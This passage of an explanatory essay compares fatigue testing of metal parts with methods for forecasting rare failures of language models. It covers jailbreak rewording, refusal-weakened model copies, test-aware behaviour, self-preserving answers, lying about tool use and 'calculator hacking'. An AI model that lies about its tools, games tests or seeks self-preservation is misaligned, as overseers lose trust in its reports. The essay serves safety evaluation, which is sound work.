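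The paper's introduction gives a more favourable figure, that 86 per cent of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. This was in the misuse experiment, with 900 prompts used to predict the worst of 90,000. Across all settings, the share was 72 per cent. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts are therefore usually informative but occasionally useless, and a developer who makes only one cannot tell which kind it is.

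Most of these results also concern the probability of one exact sentence, and a model can reveal the same fact in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. This was an easier test, though, because the forecasts extended only to 10,000 prompts. Even assuming that the worst prompt in service would match the worst in the test gave an error of only 0.47 powers of ten, a factor of 3.

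The method also worked when no one was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. They forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be, under the worst of these prompts, to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.06 powers of ten, half that of the bell-curve forecast. A model may behave differently when it can act than when it answers such a question.

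All the Claude models in these experiments date from 2024 and are several generations old. The main independent test, by Schwarzer and Niekum, used eleven open models of between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and its forecasts were much worse. It measured how often the models began a reply with an offensive word when given prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst deployment size, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

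This was a severe test, because each forecast rested on only 44 prompts and the factors describe the worst case for each model. The result is still evidence against treating the 34 per cent figure as a general property of the method. The errors also did not grow or shrink steadily with model size, so the results on small models give no reason to expect better or worse from large ones.

### Why the line might bend

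Some of the error comes from chance in which prompts are sampled. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts in the example had a $p$ of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for a million prompts would rise from 0.065 to 0.42, and if it had a $p$ of 0.00001, the forecast would fall to 0.0013. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

Choosing a straight line is a bigger risk. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random draws, shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum tends towards one of three families of distributions. Only one of them, the Gumbel, leads to the straight line. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with scaling laws, in which the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls steadily during training with the logarithm of the computing power. They suggest that picking the worst of more and more prompts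 is also a kind of optimization. This analogy gives a reason to try the line but does not derive it. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the line is not exactly straight even for scores that follow a bell curve, whose maximum does tend towards a Gumbel. It bends one way if very high scores are more common than the line implies and the other way if the scores have a ceiling.

Basquin had no theory for his line either, but decades of tests on many steels showed engineers where it held. A test can also miss a whole kind of failure. Suppose that nearly all the prompts in a test are clumsy attempts to get forbidden information, but one prompt in 10,000 in service uses a trick that works far better. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain no example of the trick. The ten highest scores then come from clumsy attempts, and the line fitted to them extends the wrong curve. Similarly, tests of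 strong steels that stopped at 10 million cycles measured only cracks that started at the surface. Schwarzer and Niekum show that missing such a group of prompts makes the forecast too low.

A fixed correction would not solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum used the method on a broader set of WildChat prompts to forecast a similar offensive-word score for ten times as many prompts as they had tested. Their forecasts were, on average, too low when based on 1,000 prompts and too high when based on 25,000.

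They propose changing the model instead. During extra training, they repeatedly split prompts into a small test set and a large service set, and adjusted the parameters to bring the forecast from the test set closer to the worst scores in the service set. The nearest parallel in metal is the high-strength steel made without inclusions, whose S-N curve stayed level. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for simply training the model to leak less. On toxic user prompts the gain was only about threefold, and in their first attempts the models stopped giving usable replies. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

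### When service prompts differ from test prompts

Everything so far assumes that the prompts in the test and the prompts in service come from the same distribution. This is the similarity principle again, and it is unusually hard to satisfy when failures are rare. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, if the number of prompts is large enough. When they drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest family of attacks and the service prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

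The requirement is hard to meet partly because small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok 3 reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering it harmfully. The chance rose to 19 per cent for the worst rewording, which asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently". In a check on 100 of the requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries for 11 per cent of requests in their original wording and 61 per cent in their worst rewording.

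Someone who wants forbidden information can reword a request after each refusal and keep whatever works best, whereas the loads on an axle do not adapt to its weaknesses. The prompts a model receives in use are then no longer random draws, and their number does not show how far the search has gone. Jones and colleagues assume attackers who do not adapt in this way, and they leave changes in the distribution of prompts to later work. They hope that past use will represent future use for many risks, and they suggest repeating the forecast with fresh prompts while a model is in use. That would help with gradual change, but it would help less against a new trick that spreads within days, or if a model behaves better in tests than in use because it can tell when it is being tested.

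### Making rare failures frequent enough to count

The straight-line method predicts failures from prompts that came close to causing them. Several groups have since developed ways to produce actual failures during testing and then calculate how rare they would normally be.

Angell and colleagues do this for a single prompt with *importance sampling*. They make a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, collect its answers and correct for the fact that the copy misbehaves more often. To make the copy, they find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it while the model runs, which weakens its refusals. Another AI model judges which answers are harmful. With $M$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_M$ from the unsafe copy, the estimate is

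$$\hat p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{P(x_i)}{U(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $P(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write that answer, $U(x_i)$ is the probability that the copy would, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there is only one harmful answer, which the copy gives with probability 0.2 and the original with probability 0.00002. In 500 tries the copy gives it about 100 times, and each of these counts as 0.00002/0.2, or 0.0001, of a failure. The total is 0.01, and dividing by 500 gives 0.00002, the original's true probability. Asking the original 500 times would almost certainly have produced no failures.

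The correction works for any copy that can produce every answer the original can, but if the copy is too different, a few answers get very large weights and make the estimate erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the copy with the original, or use the copy to produce only the first few tokens. Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. They needed only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

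This could fill the largest gap in the work of Jones and colleagues, who mostly had to use the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues took a step towards this by using 30 per cent of their rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70 per cent, and their predictions were good. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both parts, and the larger part was little more than twice the size of the smaller. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and the AI judge's mistakes carry over into its results. So far they have tried it only on small models answering single messages.

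The other approach, *subset simulation*, comes directly from structural engineering. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published it in 2001. It estimates the small probability that a structure fails by breaking that probability into a chain of larger ones. If a failure occurs in one of every 1,000 cases, an engineer can look for the worst tenth of cases, then the worst tenth of those, then the worst tenth again. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to prompts with a system called RareTrap. The system needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

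The behaviours they studied waste computing power more than they endanger anyone. One is an answer that runs to 20,000 tokens or more, and the other is an answer that repeats itself endlessly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 random prompts, a tenth of which drew answers longer than 878 tokens. Starting from those 100, they made small random changes to the numbers from which RareTrap builds its prompts, rejecting any change that brought the answer back below 878 tokens, until they again had 1,000. A tenth of these drew answers above 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of the next set drew answers above 8,118. In the last set, 335 of the 1,000 answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore

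$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 \approx 0.0003.$$

The procedure took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 0.013. For ten open models given prompts from the same source, estimates ranged from about 0.001 for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning, which exceeded the limit every time. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with random sampling in four cases and found close agreement, but they don't claim that it is accurate for much rarer events.

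These numbers depend on how the prompts are generated. RareTrap builds each prompt from 40 tokens, which it picks at random using a second language model's internal map of its vocabulary. People don't use chatbots this way, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the second model can change the estimate up to a hundredfold. For one Nemotron model, the probability of an overlong answer was 0.55 with one vocabulary map and 0.009 with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their probabilities are "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, much as engineers compare steels on one testing machine. Real conversations would be more representative, but deployment simulation, which replays them, also can't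 measure failure rates precisely when failures are rare enough.

### Whether to prefer forecasts that are too high

All of these methods make errors, so a developer has to decide whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several estimators on small models of one to four layers. The estimators predicted how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely, for tokens where this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Their own method, a relative of subset simulation, mostly did best when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, an older method could beat it because the older method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that cautious auditors of catastrophic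 risks may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue against relying on such errors for protection. The straight-line forecast often comes out too high because of how it assigns ranks to the few highest scores. The size of the excess depends on the number of points, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail, so a developer who counts on it may find it gone for the next model. Schwarzer and Niekum would rather make the forecast as accurate as possible and have the developer add a deliberate margin. Engineers do the same with S-N curves when they fit the line to the middle of the test results and then design for a stress well below it.

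## How large a safety margin must be

The margin a designer must leave below the curve depends on what the tests have left unknown. Apparently identical specimens last for different lengths of time, loads in service may be heavier than anyone measured, and a part may have a flaw or scratch that no specimen had. The *safety factor*, which is the ratio of a design's tested strength or life to what engineers expect it to need in service, has to cover all of these unknowns at once. James writes that it is really a "factor of uncertainty".

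Engineers can apply the factor to stress, by testing the part at a higher stress than it will bear in service, or to life, by testing it at the service stress and retiring it after a fraction of the life it reached. Basquin's relation converts one kind of factor into the other. If $k$ is 5, a factor of 4 on life gives the same protection as a factor of $4^{1/5}$, or about 1.32, on stress. A fourfold margin on life therefore disappears if the loads are a third heavier than expected.

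### Scatter factors in aviation rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes factors for manufacturers to use. Under the FAA's *AC 23-13A* (2005), the agency's guidance on fatigue in small aircraft, a manufacturer can test one or more complete wings until a detectable crack appears. The manufacturer averages the logarithms of the test lives, converts the average back into hours and divides it by a *scatter factor*. The result is the safe life, after which the owner must replace the part. ASTM's *F3115/F3115M-23* (2023), an industry standard, defines the scatter factor as a "statistically derived divisor" that accounts for variation in fatigue performance. The FAA's formula for it is

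$$F = 10^{\,z\sigma\sqrt{(n+1)/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of specimens, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of life, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations that the designer wants to stay below the average. The FAA sets $z$ at 3.511. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, 99.9777 per cent of parts then reach their safe life without a detectable crack, and about one in 4,500 does not.

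Suppose that one wing cracks after 100,000 hours and another after 200,000. Their average on the logarithmic scale is about 141,000 hours. The factor for two specimens of an aluminium structure is 4.00, so dividing the average by 4 gives a safe life of about 35,000 hours, roughly a third of the time the first wing took to crack.

| Evidence for an aluminium structure | Factor on life |
|---|---|
| Full-scale test of 1 specimen | 4.96 |
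| Full-scale test of 2 specimens | 4.00 |
| Full-scale test of 4 specimens | 3.54 |
| Tests of 3 separate components | 5.55 |
| Calculation from S-N curves | 8.0 |

Even testing an unlimited number of specimens would only reduce the factor to 3.10, because the parts in service would still differ from one another. Manufacturers gain more by making the test resemble the aircraft. If they test components instead of whole structures, the FAA multiplies the factor by 1.5, and if they rely on calculation, it normally requires at least 8.0. These calculations use Miner's rule, and in tests parts have failed at anywhere from half to twice the damage that the rule predicts. The FAA says it chose 8.0 because the number has given satisfactory experience in service when used with its own S-N data, and does not derive it from this error.

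The value of $\sigma$ also comes from experience, because nobody can afford to break enough wings to measure it for each design. The FAA uses 0.14 for aluminium, 0.20 for titanium and 0.25 for the strongest steels. In the formula, these values give factors of 5.0, 9.8 and 17.4 when one specimen is tested. A manufacturer who switched from aluminium to one of the strongest steels but kept the factor of 5.0 would have much less protection than before.

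A separate margin covers uncertainty about loads. The FAA's standard load spectra, which list how often loads of each size occur, set these frequencies 1.5 standard deviations above those for the average aircraft.

The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) sets a starting factor of 3.0 for airliner parts with a fixed safe life. A manufacturer may start there only if experience with similar parts shows that it understands how they carry load and fail, and if it controls production quality and tests a representative specimen. Otherwise it must justify its own factor of at least 3.0. Engineers who understand a part's failures better can therefore use a smaller margin, but the understanding the FAA asks for comes from service and testing and does not require explaining how dislocations move.

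Schijve nevertheless calls the safety factor a matter of "judicious choice". An engineer can measure scatter by breaking many specimens, but the result describes those laboratory tests, not mass-produced parts. If failures are to be extremely rare, the designer also needs to know the far end of the distribution, where there are no data and no physical argument for choosing one curve over another. The designer must also consider how bad a failure would be and what might still cause one, such as surface damage.

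The estimated share of parts that fall outside the margin depends heavily on the choice of curve. The FAA's figure of one part in 4,500 assumes a bell curve out to 3.5 standard deviations. A curve with the same standard deviation but somewhat heavier tails (Student's $t$ with five degrees of freedom) would put about one part in 320 beyond that point. Breaking a few dozen specimens would not be enough to reliably tell the two curves apart. The FAA's number is best read as a way of treating all manufacturers alike. The main evidence that the margin is large enough is that aircraft designed with it have held up.

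### What a test without failures can show

Tests of AI models mostly produce passes and failures, and often the only result that matters is that there were no failures. Statistics gives a simple limit on what this shows. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, it gets through $n$ trials without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still has a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean record satisfies

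$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A developer who runs 1,000 tests without a failure can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. That still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be zero, but the developer cannot conclude that from these tests. The 0.3 per cent limit holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of what users will send.

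Aircraft engineers learn much more from far fewer tests. The FAA calculates that testing two wings is enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that 99.822 per cent of wings will reach their safe life without a crack. An engineer who recorded only whether each wing reached that age would need about 1,700 wings without a single crack to support the same claim. Two are enough because the engineer loads them until they crack, which shows how far they outlast the safe life, and takes the shape of the distribution and the value of $\sigma$ from earlier work. Forecasts from elicitation probabilities reduce the number of tests needed in a similar way, but the line they assume rests on a much shorter record.

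Some computer systems have reliability requirements that are far too strict to verify by testing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the FAA's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show by the $3/n$ limit that a system meets this target, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a catastrophic error. This would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand.

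Two papers from 1993 examined whether software engineers could get around this problem. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. If each version failed once in 10,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would rarely fail together. But programmers who work separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Proving that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid.

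Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a reasonable person should believe after watching a program run for $t$ hours without failing. If that person has no other evidence, the chance that the program survives another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is one half, and the chance of a million is about one in a thousand. Other evidence, such as a careful development process, can raise these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could make up a difference of several powers of ten.

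Developers can test language models faster than flight software, because a model answers in seconds and they can run thousands of copies at once. At one cent each, three billion answers would cost $30 million, which a large AI company could afford, but someone would still have to judge the answers reliably. Some of the most worrying failures also involve more than a single answer. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software and websites, may work for days before it does something harmful, so each trial would also take days.

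The FAA may approve a new airliner before its full-scale fatigue test is complete, but until the test is finished, no aircraft of that type may fly more than half the number of cycles the test article has completed. The same rule would limit a chatbot that had passed 1,000 test prompts to 500 answers.

### Margins measured in capability

AI companies have looked for a different kind of margin, based on what a model can do instead of how often it fails. A model that knows too little to help anyone build a biological weapon is safe in that respect, whatever its users ask. The company describes a dangerous level of capability and then chooses tests that a model would pass before reaching it. Passing them is a warning that the company needs stronger safeguards. The gap between the level that triggers the warning and the dangerous level must cover any progress the model makes before the next test.

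Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, put numbers on this gap. The company committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method). It aimed to design the tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. Because this buffer was larger than the interval between tests, training could continue during evaluation. The ratio of buffer to interval is 1.5, which resembles a safety factor. Engineers can use a measured curve to convert a factor on stress into a factor on life, but no comparable curve connects effective compute with a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

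The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also calls for a margin. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires providers of the models that pose the most serious risks to include a suitable safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that someone might get around. These correspond quite well to the uncertainties a fatigue engineer has to cover. The code leaves the size of the margin to the company and does not fix a unit. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also includes "appropriate safety margins" among the requirements for evaluations in its template for companies writing their own safety frameworks.

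"Appropriate" is a reasonable word when nobody knows the right number. But while the FAA can tell a manufacturer that a factor of 3.5 is too small for a single aluminium wing, a regulator has no such basis for telling an AI company that its margin is too small.

### Perplexity as a unit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed *perplexity* as a common unit. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of the company's models and suggested that other companies do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. For each token, a tester takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of $-\log p$ over all the tokens is the loss, and perplexity is $e$ raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

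On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure because it was their "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

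Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit by itself. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, so it leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks and teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two further objections from Anthropic. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could spend the intervening time finding better ways to train models.

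Loss can miss large differences in capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in models whose parameters anyone can download. At equal perplexity, newer models were more capable, and their scores on a general capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall. If that held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially if the limit led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

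Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing them but notes that they depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. A company close to a limit would want its score to look worse than it was, and it might be able to use choices like these to achieve that.

These problems might have solutions, such as a standard test text and a second measure for reinforcement learning. Pachocki himself proposed using perplexity together with other measurements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, raised a harder problem when he said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. An engineer who knows the stress on a part can read its expected life from the S-N curve. Perplexity provides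 a scale with units, which effective compute and benchmark scores only partly do, but no comparable curve shows at what perplexity a model will be able to attack a power grid or deceive the people monitoring it.

### When every model is a new alloy

Engineers can trust a scatter factor for aluminium because they have spent decades cracking aluminium wings in laboratories, and the material has changed little. AI companies, however, replace their models every few months. Each new model is like a new alloy. Results for the old one suggest what to expect, but they cannot show that the old margin is still large enough. For example, the rule linking fatigue limit to strength held for many steels but failed for the strongest ones.

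Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks for AI agents. Newer models were clearly more accurate, but their overall reliability was only slightly better. The researchers ran each task several times to measure, among other things, consistency, which is higher when a model's results scatter less. If a model succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its consistency is $(2p-1)^2$. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The overall reliability score leaves out harmful actions, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent.

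The speed of progress also determines how long a capability margin lasts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If a company had set a limit 0.05 below the loss of its current model, it would have had more than two years to prepare its safeguards at the old rate, but less than four months at the new rate.

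The faster rate may not last. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up the first stage of training. The company may have solved that problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. This explanation is plausible, and the data come from one company's models on one small set of text. But a company that had based its margin on the trend up to 2025 would still have made it far too small for 2026, whether the cause was a lasting acceleration or a one-time catch-up.

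Benchmark scores can change even faster. In March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, according to the foundation, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A company that had set its warning level at 50 per cent in March would have seemed to have a margin of more than 49 points, which would have lasted at most eight months. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 per cent on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The software around the model therefore changed its score by almost 30 points, and a margin has to cover that difference as well as any progress before the next test.

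## Testing under realistic use

An S-N test repeats one load until the specimen breaks, but an aircraft wing meets gusts of many sizes, and no two flights are alike. To use S-N curves for such parts, engineers needed a way to add up the effects of different loads. Palmgren proposed the simplest one in 1923 and, as Schijve notes, gave no physical derivation for it. Suppose a part would last $N_1$ cycles at one stress and $N_2$ at another. Then $n_1$ cycles at the first stress use up the fraction $n_1/N_1$ of its life, and the part fails when the fractions for all the stresses add up to 1:

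$$\frac{n_1}{N_1} + \frac{n_2}{N_2} + \dots = 1.$$

Engineers call this Miner's rule, after a later author who assumed in 1945 that damage is proportional to the work the metal absorbs, and that this work grows in proportion to the number of cycles.

A part might last 1,000,000 cycles at 200 MPa and, by Basquin's relation, about 3,050,000 at 160 MPa. After 500,000 cycles at 200 MPa, it has used half its life. If the stress then drops to 160 MPa, the part should last about 1,525,000 more cycles, which is half of 3,050,000.

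By about 1960, tests had shown that the order of loads affects how long metal lasts, although according to the rule it should make no difference. Hardrath and colleagues applied the same mix of loads to notched aluminium specimens in different orders, and the lives differed by factors of about 3.

A single heavy load can even lengthen a part's life. It permanently stretches the metal at the root of a notch, and when the load comes off, the surrounding metal springs back and compresses the stretched region. Cracks then start later and grow more slowly. Miner's rule cannot account for this, because it describes damage with one number that starts at zero in a new part and can only rise.

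The rule also underestimates the damage from small loads. A load below the fatigue limit would never break the part by itself, so $N$ is infinite and the rule counts no damage. But once larger loads have started a crack, the small ones can extend it. Engineers partly correct for this by continuing the sloping part of the S-N curve below the limit. Schijve calls the result a rough estimate and does not expect an accurate rule for varying loads in the near future.

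### Replaying flights

Engineers responded by measuring the loads in service and reproducing them in the laboratory. After a fatal Lufthansa crash in 1927, engineers in Germany began to record how gusts strained aircraft wings. In the early 1930s, their instrument used a diamond to scratch a trace of the strain onto glass, which an engineer read under a microscope. Engineers counted the peaks of each size in these traces to produce load spectra. Teichmann worked out several ways of counting and knew that all of them discarded the order of the loads.

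No testing machine of the time could imitate random gusts, so Ernst Gassner ran small loads, then larger ones, then small ones again, in blocks that roughly matched the proportions of small and large loads in service. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, manufacturers often tested complete aircraft, but in many of these tests the wing met identical gusts on every simulated flight. Engineers had used Miner's rule to choose a gust that should do as much damage as the real mixture, so any error in the rule also affected the test. Hydraulic machines with electronic control later made this simplification unnecessary. In 1968 a test of the Fokker F-28's wing simulated a sequence of flights in different kinds of weather, with large and small gusts mixed together as they are in the air.

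Schijve ranks such service-simulation tests above any calculation. They can also be quicker, because a machine can apply ten or more loads a second, whereas a calculation with Miner's rule first requires an S-N curve from many specimens. But a test compresses years of service into days, which leaves little time for corrosion. Each test also reproduces only one load history, so the engineer has to decide which operator's to use. One F-28 operator met gusts close to those Fokker had designed for. Another, which flew a single aircraft for business executives, recorded a much milder spectrum, because executives do not fly in stormy weather.

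### Replaying conversations

Many safety tests for language models consist of prompts that developers wrote or selected for their difficulty. The results help to compare models, but they do not show how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a method much closer to the F-28 test. The method, called *deployment simulation*, replays past conversations using a model that the company has not yet released. It has five steps.

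The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model, after software has removed identifying details. They delete everything after each sampled message, and the new model writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT. An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. The researchers add any it finds to their list, finalize the instructions that a grading model will use to recognize each kind, and record the share of replies with each kind as a fixed forecast. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

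This procedure preserves the order of events, which Miner's rule ignores. A user's tenth message may be harmless by itself but risky after the previous nine, and the new model receives all ten in their original order. The replayed conversations also look genuine because they come from real use, and GPT-5.2 classified them as tests about as often as it did real conversations.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven categories concern disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the others concern honesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The sample left out business customers, software that uses the models directly, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. The forecasts therefore apply to only part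 of the service, much as one F-28 operator's gust records came from only one kind of flying.

### How good the forecasts were

The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases where the real rate of one of these behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The prompts had produced no failures of this kind in any model, so they could not indicate a change.

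Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model, which lets even a crude forecast get the ranking mostly right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing has changed since GPT-5.2.

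The simulation did not clearly outperform that assumption. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time ($p = 0.66$).

| Behaviour (rate per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
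|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation successfully forecast the rate of lying about tools, coming within 5 per cent even though the rate more than tripled. In the scoring, the error on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled this success, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

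In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had performed a search. This first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast that it would become about six times rarer in GPT-5.4, but it became about three times more common.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. For 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate than assuming no change, compared with 3 of the other 9. These large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. The split also partly favours the simulation, because it selects the cases where assuming no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

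The history of the forecasts also shows why it matters to freeze them. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and a revised set on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the results did not influence the revision. The team later found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error had made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was, and correcting it removed the simulation's apparent lead over that assumption.

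Finding new kinds of failure is a different task from forecasting known ones. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. This is encouraging, but it is a single case identified afterwards, and the behaviour was common enough to find easily.

### Where the errors came from

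A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the simulated conditions differ from those in ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Since the model and the kind of use were the same, any remaining difference beyond sampling noise had to come from the simulation. An engineer could check a fatigue test the same way by testing a part whose service life is already known.

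Flaws in the simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. Vibration in one of Moore and Kommers's fatigue machines had similarly distorted their results.

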